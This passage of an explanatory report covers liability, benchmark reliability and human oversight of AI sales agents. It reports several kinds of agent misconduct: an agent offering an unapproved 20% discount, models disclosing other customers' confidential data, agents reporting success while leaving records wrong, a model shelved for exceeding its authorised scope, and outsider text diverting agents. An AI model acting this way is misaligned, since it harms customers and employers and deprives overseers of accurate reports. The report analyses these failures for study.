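The Act also deals with mistakes, mainly the customer's. If a customer types 1,000 units instead of 100 and the company's agent gives him no chance to correct the entry, he can undo the order. He must tell the company promptly, return what he received and have had no benefit from it. A company has no matching right when its own agent makes the mistake. Unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, the company must rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake. That law is most likely to help if the customer had reason to know something was wrong, as he would with an offer of 90% off but probably not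 with one of 20% off.

These rules may fit a language model less well than an automatic reordering system. The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, and they expected courts to adapt if that changed. Proskauer adds that "programming and use" may involve people with different aims. In Marta's case, the vendor wrote the agent's instructions, an administrator chose automatic sending, and she supplied the name. If the vendor had designed the agent to put winning replies above almost everything else, the employer would have some reason to blame the vendor, but it might not succeed in holding it responsible. Proskauer found that the makers of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did, and even required users to cover claims that arose from them.

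### What Air Canada's chatbot cost

A customer may have a claim even without a contract on the promised terms. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the money.

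The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and considered the chatbot simply part of the airline's website.

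Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. He saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a website against another, so the airline was liable despite the correct policy page. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost 979.48 at the reduced fare. The damages were the difference, 650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

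A business customer who received the 20% offer from Marta's agent could make a similar argument if her employer then charged the full price. A personal email from a named seller is at least as good a reason to rely on an offer as a chatbot's answer. But he would have to show a loss, for example that he had turned down a cheaper supplier because of the offer. A court might also expect a professional buyer to check a surprising price.

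The decision offers little support for broader conclusions. Hedley (2024), in an email to a mailing list of legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada never explained its argument about the chatbot or submitted the contract terms on which it relied, so Rivers had no good defence to weigh. The chatbot also appeared openly as the airline's and used no employee's name, so the case provides no guidance on what Marta herself might owe.

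### Duties of whoever sends or calls

An email can break the law even if every word in it is true. The American CAN-SPAM Act covers all commercial email, including email between businesses. According to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency that enforces it, each message must have an accurate "From" line and subject, make clear that it is an advertisement, and include a postal address and a way to opt out. The sender has 10 business days to honour an opt-out. Suppose a customer opts out after an email from Jonas, and three weeks later Marta's agent emails the same customer because the two sellers' lists are separate. The company has probably broken the law, even though neither seller wrote the second email.

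The "From" line must identify the person or business that initiated the message. An email that an agent writes and sends from Marta's real address probably satisfies this rule, since the recipient can trace it to her company. The rule protects recipients from being misled about where an email came from, but it doesn't guarantee that Marta chose the words.

A company can't contract away these duties by hiring another firm to send its email. Both the company whose product the message promotes and the company that sends it may be liable, for up to $53,088 per email. An agent that sent HubSpot's limit of 1,000 emails a day with a defective opt-out link could in theory create $53 million in liability in one day. Actual penalties are far smaller. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action* describes how Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over allegations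 that it sent too many emails, with no effective opt-out and no postal address. The FTC called this its largest CAN-SPAM penalty, but it equals the maximum for only about 56 emails.

Under Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), a company generally needs a person's consent before sending them marketing email, unless they are an existing customer who has had a chance to refuse. This rule protects consumers and sole traders but not companies, so it would cover only some of Marta's leads. It binds anyone who sends such an email or "instigates" its sending, and the email may not conceal on whose behalf it is sent. An employer that uses an agent to email Marta's leads would seem to instigate those emails, regardless of whose name is on them.

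Calls face stricter limits in the United States. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the FCC, the federal communications regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial in this sense. The ruling only applied the existing restrictions to these voices, so the headline of the FCC's announcement, which called them illegal in robocalls, went too far, as a commentary on JD Supra explained. A company needs the called person's prior written consent to use such a voice for telemarketing, unless an exemption applies. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), this is true even with a human on the line, if that human is controlling an artificial voice to make it seem that a person is speaking. Marta therefore couldn't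 make calls in a synthetic copy of her own voice lawful just by listening in.

The ruling doesn't settle every future case, because the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act in private lawsuits. After its ruling, the FCC also proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new transparency rules for them in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*.

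### Artisan's two weeks without LinkedIn

Platforms can enforce their own rules suddenly. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up known for billboards that read "Stop hiring humans", sells an agent called Ava that finds potential customers and contacts them. In December 2025 the company's entire presence on LinkedIn disappeared, leaving only error messages. Many people assumed that Artisan's agents had been spamming LinkedIn's users.

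Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, Artisan's chief executive, confirmed the ban to the news site TechCrunch but gave different reasons. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Perché LinkedIn aveva buttato fuori dalla sua rete la startup Artisan* relays his account that LinkedIn objected to the use of its name on Artisan's website, where Artisan compared features of the available data. LinkedIn was also concerned that some of Artisan's data suppliers had scraped its site (copied information by automated means), against its terms. LinkedIn's email arrived on 19 December. Artisan removed every mention of LinkedIn from its website, checked its suppliers and was back on LinkedIn after two weeks of emails with LinkedIn staff whose names it never learned.

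Carmichael-Jack has an obvious interest in denying the spam story, but his version is consistent with LinkedIn restoring Artisan after the company had dealt with the name and the suppliers. He also played down the damage, saying that very little of Artisan's data came from LinkedIn and that enquiries from potential customers rose daily during the ban.

A salesperson is less likely to profit from the publicity. Anyone at Artisan who sold through the company's LinkedIn presence lost that channel, even if she had never dealt with a data supplier. Someone whose own profile was also taken down would have lost access to contacts built up over years. If half of Marta's 4 monthly sales began on LinkedIn, two weeks without it would cost her about one sale, or 500.

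LinkedIn banned Artisan, and nothing in Carmichael-Jack's account suggests that it also suspended Artisan's customers, so the case doesn't show that Marta would lose her profile for using Ava. But an agent that worked through her own profile would put her at greater risk of a ban, because LinkedIn would see the activity under her name. The fault could lie with a supplier two contracts away from her, which she didn't choose and may never have heard of.

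### Who pays inside the company

Customers and regulators will usually hold the company responsible, because it makes the contract and has the money. The company is unlikely to sue Marta over a discount, but it can give her a poor review, withhold a commission, warn her or dismiss her, within the limits of her contract and local employment law.

The discounted deal brought in 1,000 less than the lowest price Marta could have approved herself. Suppose her employer cancels her commission of 500 because the sale broke its discount policy. The customer keeps his price, and the vendor pays nothing because its terms exclude liability. Marta bears half of the loss, although she had less control over the offer than her employer or the vendor.

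A manager couldn't justify this by saying that the email was legally Marta's. The law attributes an agent's acts to the business that uses it so that outsiders don't have to find out who did what inside the company. A manager works there and can look up who chose automatic sending, whether anyone set a limit on discounts, and whether Marta had a chance to stop the email. These facts are a much better basis for blame than the name in the signature.

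A self-employed seller who chose and configured the agent herself has no employer to pay the customer first, and she cannot blame anyone else's settings. She has probably also accepted the vendor's terms in her own name. She therefore bears the loss herself when she is liable to outsiders, at least for what she sells on her own account.

### Whether switching it on counts as consent

Marta's employer may reply that she switched the agent on herself, and so agreed to whatever it sends. The argument has three premises: she knew what the agent would do, she was free to leave it off, and she could have expected this kind of message. If all three are true, she consented to the email and should answer for it as if she had written it.

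Section 14 of UETA has a similar rule for the person on the other side of a deal. An individual can form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something that they are "free to refuse to perform" and that they know, or have reason to know, will complete the transaction. The drafters give the example of someone who clicks "agree" after having the chance to see the conditions. Marta's tick in HubSpot's box looks similar, but it is much harder to say what she agreed to.

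Marta knows that the agent will email her leads, but not what it will write, especially in HubSpot's adaptive setting. She could read the emails, but at 1,000 a day and 20 seconds each, that would take her more than five and a half hours a day. Even approving each message wouldn't necessarily prove that she knew what it said, since Proskauer expects people who have grown used to such tools to approve transactions without checking them carefully. Her general knowledge supports a general duty to set the agent up sensibly and correct the mistakes she finds, but it doesn't amount to knowing about the discount.

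Marta's freedom to refuse depends on her employer. If the company requires the agent, she ticks the box because she was told to, which doesn't show that she wants it. The employer can also put indirect pressure on her, for example by raising everyone's quota from 4 sales a month to 5 because the agent should bring in one more. Marta may still leave the agent off, but she will then probably miss her quota. She has no choice about Salesforce's setting for automatic updates, because an administrator turns it on. The premise is most plausible for a self-employed seller who compared several products and picked one, or for an employee whose colleagues do well without the agent.

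Anyone who uses a language model can expect some mistakes, even without knowing how often they occur, so the employer may say that Marta accepted the risk. But the employer could expect them too, and it was in a better position to cap discounts in the software or delay the emails. The kind of mistake also matters. Marta could foresee a clumsy sentence or a wrong weekday, but hardly a 20% discount if nobody had told her that the agent could quote prices. The meeting with her old employer's customer is harder for her to excuse, because she alone knew about her promise and could have asked for those customers to be excluded.

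The answer can also change from one day to the next. Suppose Marta discovers on Monday that the agent has offered someone 20% off, and she is free to switch the agent off. If she says nothing and leaves it running, she can't claim on Tuesday that the next offer surprised her. She also has a reason to keep quiet, since each discounted sale earns her 500 as long as nobody notices. If she instead reports the offer and her manager tells her to keep the agent on, the next discount is his decision.

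## How reliably agents do sales and CRM work

The risk Marta takes by leaving her agent on depends on how often it goes wrong, which it can do in three ways. It can do the task badly, for example by quoting the wrong price. It can exceed its authorised scope, meaning what the employer and the seller have allowed it to do, for example by offering a discount nobody approved. And it can break a confidence, for example by telling one customer what another pays. An agent may avoid one of these failures but not another. If a customer asks what his competitor ordered last month, an agent that answers promptly and accurately completes the task but breaks a confidence.

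An average success rate can hide such leaks almost completely, because few customers ask for confidential information. If one in 100 does, an agent that always reveals it can still handle 99% of its conversations correctly. Rare leaks also become likely at high volume. Suppose Marta's agent sends 300 emails a month, and each has a one in 200 chance of disclosing something it shouldn't. The chance of at least one leak in a month is then 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. One such leak would probably bother Marta more than a dozen emails with the wrong weekday.

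### How errors multiply within a task

Suppose a customer asks Marta for a quote. Her agent has to read the email, identify the customer, open the right deal, find the product, look up the price, check the discount limit, write the quote, send it, change the deal stage and record what it did. If it gets each of these ten steps right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right with a probability of

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

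so almost one quote in five contains a mistake. To get 98% of the quotes right, it would need to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step.

The calculation assumes that mistakes occur independently and that the agent never corrects one, and neither assumption is quite true. An agent that searches for a customer and finds nothing may recover by trying another spelling. But if it opens the wrong customer's record at the second step, it may complete the next eight steps without another mistake and still produce a quote for the wrong person.

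### CRMArena-Pro, a simulated company from 2025

The best-known test of agents in this field is *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), by Salesforce's own researchers. They used a language model to generate records for two simulated companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, and loaded the records into real Salesforce systems. The company selling to businesses has 29,101 records, including 1,465 leads, 1,170 opportunities and more than 4,000 call transcripts, and the other has 54,569. Twenty people who used Salesforce several times a day tried out the systems, and roughly two-thirds judged the data realistic or very realistic.

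The test has 19 kinds of task, with 100 questions of each kind for each company. Four of them matter most to a seller:

- In lead qualification, the agent reads call transcripts and company policy, and names any of the four BANT factors that the lead fails to meet.
- In lead routing, it applies a written policy to choose a seller for a new lead.
- In quote approval, it checks a quote's price and set-up against company policy and identifies the article that the quote violates, if any.
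- In stage correction, it decides from the records whether a deal is at the right one of five stages, and names the correct stage if not.

The routing policy in the published example first finds the sellers who cover the lead's region. It then picks the one with the most accepted quotes, using workload only to break ties. This is close to the rule that gave every lead to Jonas and none to Marta.

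In the single-turn version, the agent gets all the information about the task at once. In the multi-turn version, another language model plays a user who reveals the information gradually, so the agent has to ask for what is missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of the nine models in the single-turn version. The table gives its scores in per cent.

| Group of tasks | Sells to businesses, single-turn | Sells to businesses, multi-turn | Sells to consumers, single-turn | Sells to consumers, multi-turn |
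|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, including lead routing | 83.0 | 54.5 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Policy, including lead qualification and quote approval | 41.0 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 25.8 |
| Text, including stage correction | 34.7 | 20.7 | 36.2 | 19.8 |
| Database, including conversion rates | 57.6 | 38.3 | 64.9 | 35.9 |
| Average | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |

The model did well when it had a rule to follow and much worse when it had to judge a conversation. That is a problem for sellers, because qualifying a lead or moving a deal to another stage usually depends on what somebody said. But the scores are group averages, so the score for stage correction alone may be higher or lower than 35%.

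Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. In nine, the model had not obtained all the information it needed. The simulated user was at fault in only one. Models that asked more questions generally did better, so an agent that rarely asks Marta questions isn't necessarily a good one.

In every CRMArena-Pro task, the agent only searched the records and gave an answer. The instructions for stage correction even include a note that the agent doesn't need to update the stage. A wrong answer therefore changes no records, whereas an agent with permission to edit Marta's deals would have put it into the forecast.

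### Would the agent keep a secret?

Huang and colleagues tested confidentiality separately, with 240 questions for each company. Some were requests for another customer's details, such as "Could you tell me about Jackson Kim's order?" from someone other than Jackson Kim. Others were requests for internal figures or for company knowledge such as unpublished pricing rules. The agent's instructions stated that it was dealing with a customer, and the only correct response was to refuse.

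The models almost never refused. At the company selling to businesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 0.4% of the single-turn questions, or one in 240. The highest rate for any model was 2.9%. Failures to refuse don't lower the scores in the table, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro without learning that it almost never refused these questions from customers.

The researchers then added explicit instructions to decline such requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose to 24.2%, but its score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, refused most often, at 62.9%, and its score on the ordinary tasks, already poor, did not fall. Its refusal rate dropped to 47.9% in conversation.

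The models failed to keep information confidential most of the time, even after they were told to. It's a little unfair to blame a model that had no such instruction, though a new employee at a sales desk would hardly need to be told not to read out one customer's order to another. An employer can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent access only to the records it needs.

### Newer models and newer tests

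Models have improved so much since May 2025 that these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the weakness came from a lack of training on this kind of work. By October 2025, Lai and colleagues had trained a small model on an earlier Salesforce test that used different simulated data. Its single-turn average on CRMArena-Pro rose from about 20% to 55.6% for the company selling to businesses and 57.1% for the other, roughly level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model beat Gemini on database questions but scored only 27.3% and 31.3% on the policy tasks, which include lead qualification and quote approval.

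Later tests let agents change records and then check the result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), another Salesforce study, gave 16 systems 555 tasks in nine fields, from retail to sales. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check set for the task. These checks may cover the agent's reply, its actions and their order, the final records, and anything it had to leave alone. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. These scores can't be compared directly with those from CRMArena-Pro because the tasks differ too much.

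One failed attempt shows why the final records matter. An agent handled a $15.50 purchase, and its reply, its actions and their order all passed. But it had checked out twice, so the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined in this way, judging the replies alone would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points. Marta would tend to make the same mistake, because she sees what her agent writes more easily than what it does.

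Only 18 of the 555 tasks concern sales. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18, while the weakest system passed 12. A perfect score on so few tasks is weak evidence of perfect reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing all 18, and with 16 systems in the test, one of them is quite likely to do so by luck.

*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Salesforce trained for business software. On a test of 97 tasks, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 79% for the model it was built from. But on the sales development tasks both scored 84%, below the much older GPT-4.1 at 95%. Each field had only about 19 tasks, so one task is about five points and differences within a field could easily be due to chance.

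*Sales Research Agent & Sales Research Bench* (Bhol, 2025) presents a Microsoft test in which the company's own product came first in all eight categories, whereas Salesforce published results in which competitors' models beat its own. Microsoft wrote the 200 questions, chose the weights and had language models grade the answers and charts. Its agent scored 78.2, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65.2 and ChatGPT with GPT-5 at 54.1. The lowest possible grade is 20, so 78.2 doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were right. One question asks which sellers have the largest gap between actual sales and estimated value, and a wrong answer might lead a manager to question the wrong seller about her forecasts.

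### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A seller needs an agent that does the same job correctly every week. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and several universities, tested each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. None are sales tasks, but like sales work they involve talking to someone, following a policy and editing records. The tasks took 4.4 to 8.8 actions on average, depending on the field.

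Claude Opus 5 had the best average, with 66.5% of attempts correct, and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 57.4%, nine points lower, but got only 17.6% of the tasks right every time, 30 points lower. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, averaged 58.3%.

These results also show that the simple multiplication is wrong to assume the same chance of failure on every task. If Claude Opus 5 had failed at random in this way, its chance of getting a given task right 20 times in a row would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. It would probably not have managed this with any of the 507 tasks, but it did so with 241, and it succeeded about 36% of the time on the others. Employers can therefore test an agent repeatedly on their own work, hand over the tasks that always go well and keep the rest.

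In most failed attempts, the agent ran into a tool error or couldn't find a record, and either didn't recover or carried on as if it had succeeded. A seller would find it hardest to notice the failures in which the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. These made up about 10% of failures, averaged across the models.

### Staying within scope

An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, so a test of whether agents obey prohibitions also has to measure whether they complete their tasks. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks contain at least one explicit prohibition, such as an action the agent must not try or a record it must not change. Across all 16 systems, the agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in 66.8%.

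That figure measures the whole system, not just the model. The software around each model gave it only the tools for one part of the job at a time, so on some turns it had no way to take the forbidden action. With a wider choice of tools, the same models might have broken more prohibitions. Text from outsiders, such as a customer's email, can also divert an agent from what its user wanted.

OpenAI had a more serious problem of this kind with GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model. In September 2026 it shelved the model's public release, which was planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

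This is weak evidence about the sales tools that companies use today. They run on other models, and an agent that can only send emails and edit two fields has far fewer ways to overstep than a general model with many tools. But an agent with few tools can still overstep. Marta's agent offered a customer 20% off using only email, which it was allowed to use. The case also shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within its scope, so an employer should test for this again when its vendor switches to a newer model.

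### What a simulated company leaves out

The records in CRMArena-Pro are unusually tidy. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and checked that the contents were plausible before testing any agents. A real CRM may contain the same customer twice, with an opt-out on one record and a friendly note on the other. It may also lack the most important fact, such as a price Marta agreed over lunch and never entered. If an agent needs three facts about a customer and each is correct in 90% of the records, it will have all three right 73% of the time, even if it makes no mistakes.

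It is hard to say how inaccurate real CRM records are. Companies that sell data-cleaning tools publish surveys in which managers say that much of their CRM data is wrong or out of date, but the managers are usually estimating, and the companies benefit from alarming answers. An employer can get a better figure by drawing 100 of its customer records at random and checking them with the customers. If 20 are wrong, the true share of wrong records is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to decide whether to clean up the data before letting an agent act on it.

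Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the customer cooperates, keeps the same goal throughout and supplies any missing fact when the agent asks. Marta's customers change their minds, exaggerate a competitor's offer, or say they have a budget when they only hope to get one. A customer who asks for 50 licences on Monday and 20 on Thursday may have lost interest, or may have checked how many of his staff need one. Agents might handle him well, but these tests don't measure how they respond to such changes.

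Nobody's pay depends on a simulated deal. An agent loses one point for entering the wrong stage, whether the deal is worth 500 or 500,000. For Marta, the same mistake matters much more if the deal is large or if it happens the night before her pay review. Pay also affects what sellers record. A seller who has already met her quota may leave a nearly finished deal at an early stage so that it counts towards the next quarter. Her records are then deliberately wrong, which creates a problem for an agent that learns from them or corrects them. This problem doesn't arise in a simulated company where nobody is paid.

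### A fair comparison with human sellers

Human sellers make mistakes too, as defenders of these tools point out, but the published tests provide little evidence of how many. The professionals who tried out CRMArena-Pro had 45 minutes to attempt five of its tasks. Huang and colleagues report how realistic these professionals found the data, but not how many answers they got right, so we can't tell whether a person would have scored higher than the best model's 58%.

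A fair comparison would give the agent and the person the same records and tasks, and it would count the work that people leave undone. Suppose Marta has 40 open deals. Each week she updates the stage of 20 and gets 19 right. Half of the 20 she doesn't get to are out of date, so 29 of the 40 stages are correct. An agent that updates all 40 and gets 80% right leaves 32 correct. It makes more mistakes per update than she does, but the overall forecast is more accurate.

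The comparison should also include the total cost of the mistakes. Ten emails with a clumsy sentence may cost nothing, while one unauthorised discount cost Marta's employer 1,000. It should separately count how often agents and human sellers exceed their authority or break confidentiality, since sellers also promise things they shouldn't and gossip about their customers.

Errors in the same direction do more damage than the same number of scattered ones. If 20 sellers each put one deal of 10,000 at the wrong stage, some too early and some too late, the errors partly cancel out in the forecast. If one agent works for all 20 and mistakes polite interest for a request for a quote, it may move all 20 deals from a stage with a 20% chance of closing to one with a 60% chance, which makes the forecast 80,000 too high.

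How long a mistake lasts also matters, and an agent's mistake may last longer if Marta never saw the change. When she enters the wrong stage herself, she remembers what she entered, so she may realise the mistake the next time she speaks to the customer.

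## What makes human review meaningful

An employer worried about such mistakes can have a person check what the software proposes. That check can also take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If someone at Marta's company really reviews how the software assigns her leads, the article doesn't protect her, however much income she loses.

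Review is meaningful if someone examines a decision before it takes effect, has the information, time, competence and authority to change it, and isn't penalized for doing so. Suppose the software proposes a seller for each new lead and Marta's manager has to confirm the proposal. He must see it before Marta or Jonas gets the lead. He needs to know how the software chooses, how many leads each seller has had this month, and perhaps that Marta met this customer at a trade fair, which isn't in the CRM. He needs time to consider these facts, and enough experience to know what he can and can't conclude from a score of 80. If he prefers Marta, he must be able to give her the lead.

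An employer can discourage overrides without forbidding them, so a penalty is easy to miss. If confirming takes one click and overriding takes a five-minute written explanation, a manager with 50 leads to assign before lunch will mostly confirm. His director may also get a monthly list of overrides that lost the sale, but no list of confirmed proposals that did. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, quotes the ICO's view that reviewers need the authority to override and confidence "that they will not be penalised for so doing".

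### Sign-off, monitoring and appeal

A large company submits an enquiry through the website, and the software proposes assigning it to Jonas. The manager reviews that decision if he reads the enquiry and considers both Jonas and the other seller before either of them gets it, rather than just signing off by pressing "approve all" on a list of 50 leads.

On Friday he may notice that Jonas received 60% of the week's leads. This is monitoring, and it lets him change next week's split but not Monday's assignment. If Marta complains, he may also look at the case again. In this appeal he has the same powers as on Monday, but Jonas has now spoken to the customer twice, and reassigning the lead would annoy them both.

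Under British law, the right to appeal an automated decision doesn't count as human involvement in making it. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone to let the person concerned obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply because nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, so an employer can't cite them as proof that somebody was. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it, and says this decision lacks meaningful human involvement. Marta's employer would be in the same position if the only human review it offered was the chance to ask her manager.

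Work done before the decision doesn't count as human review either. According to the ICO, designing the system is too remote from any particular outcome, and someone who only enters the data hasn't reviewed the result. Marta therefore isn't a reviewer just because she types in the call notes that the software later uses to assess her.

### Four legal wordings

The British statute defines a solely automated decision only as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's commentary (Leiu, 2026).

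Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, the reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. They should be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that the draft puts more weight on the reviewer's capacity than the earlier guidance did.

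The draft's list omits sufficient time and freedom from penalties, though the ICO calls the list non-exhaustive. Its example of good practice also gives little detail. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO doesn't say whether the manager asks why the employee was late or only checks that the software counted correctly, which doesn't seem to take much discretion.

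The guidance may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and doesn't appear to have published a final version by early October. It says on its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will withdraw the previous version once it publishes the final one.

In the EU, the data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If a person routinely applies the software's output without influencing it, the guidelines don't count that as human involvement. According to a summary on LexBlog, a legal blog network, these guidelines and older ICO guidance mainly call for reviewers to actively check the recommendation, consider all available input data, and weigh up and interpret the result. Taken literally, this is a lot to ask for a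 score like Microsoft's, which drew on more than 200 data points, because no manager could weigh them all in two minutes.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act's high-risk uses include allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, and evaluating their performance. Routing leads to sellers by their past sales may therefore count as high-risk, but a score that concerns only customers probably doesn't.

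California's rules define automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the requirements for human involvement: the person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. This is close to the British draft, but the two treat simple rules differently. Employment law firm Littler's *California's long-awaited final regulations* says that even an algorithm that screens out applicants without a certain certificate may be covered. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a rule set by a person makes no decision. A rule that sends all northern leads to Jonas would be the manager's decision in Britain. It's harder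 to say whose decision it is when the rule sends each lead to the seller with the most sales, because that rule is simple but also evaluates people.

| Text | Must a person review each significant decision? | What follows if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR with the ICO's draft | Yes, before it takes effect | The employer must usually provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision |
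| EU GDPR with the European guidelines | Yes, to keep the decision outside Article 22 | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Generally no, but people must be able to oversee the system | The duty of oversight still applies |
| California's rules | Yes, on the wording of the test | The rules on automated decisions apply |

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a technology body for London's local authorities, and the law firm Shoosmiths, separates two roles that human review has under British law. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can also be a legal duty in itself. The first role gives employers a reason to claim that a person reviews their decisions. Littler tells employers that adequate human involvement removes their technology from California's rules "entirely". Under the AI Act, however, a high-risk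 system remains high-risk no matter how carefully people supervise it.

Employers' own accounts of their checking are therefore weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. It adds that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that people remain involved in many of them. But Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Both findings can be true, since the survey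 covers all kinds of AI use, but an employer's description of a system as "decision support" isn't enough to show that people are involved in its decisions.

### Who the reviewer is

Marta's manager can protect her income by reviewing how a lead is routed. When Marta approves an email that the agent drafted in her name, she protects the customer from a wrong price, her employer from a bad promise and herself from embarrassment, but her approval has no effect on the 60 leads that never reached her. An employer that advertises "human control at every step" may let sellers approve emails without having anyone review how leads are routed.

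The manager has his own interests when he reviews the software's decisions. His director probably judges him by the team's total sales, which may not fall if the software favours Jonas over an equally good Marta. He therefore has a strong reason to catch a lead that goes to someone incompetent, but little reason to notice the split of leads between Jonas and Marta drifting slowly from even to 60–40. A reviewer from another team would be fairer, but would know less about the sellers and their customers.

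Marta couldn't take over this review, because she would be choosing between Jonas's income and her own. The British safeguard also requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", which is the organisation responsible for the data. So a button that lets her approve her own allocation wouldn't by itself satisfy the safeguard.

The seller is much better placed to review changes to her deals, because she was on the call and knows whether the customer said "send me something" out of interest or politeness. But she may want to hold back a nearly finished deal until next quarter. Her approval therefore protects her from wrong entries made in her name more than it protects the company from wrong entries that suit her.

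Sellers can also lack authority. Marta can stop an email that offers 20% off, but someone who is allowed to give that discount has to approve it.

### How long a review takes

Salesforce's agent produced 80 recommendations a month for the average seller. Reviewing that many at two minutes each would take Marta 160 minutes a month, or 8 minutes per working day. Two minutes seems enough if the software shows her the transcript line behind each recommendation, because she remembers the rest of the conversation. Someone who wasn't part of the conversation might have to read the whole transcript.

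Her manager has a harder job. If he supervises ten sellers who each receive 100 leads a month, he has 1,000 assignments to review. At two minutes each, the reviews would take him 33 hours a month, or an hour and 40 minutes every working day.

An agent can write more emails than a person can properly review. If it writes 300 drafts a day, less than a third of HubSpot's limit, Marta would need five hours to review them at one minute each. If she has only one hour, she has 12 seconds for each. A 100-word email takes about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so she would have to approve it before reading half of it or checking any prices.

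Before buying the software, an employer can multiply the number of items to review by a realistic reading time for each. If the total exceeds the hours available, reviewers will not review every item, even if the procedure requires it.

### What people do with an approval button

Even a reviewer with enough time may stop paying attention. The most relevant recent experiment comes from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before running a command on the computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which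 could not actually run.

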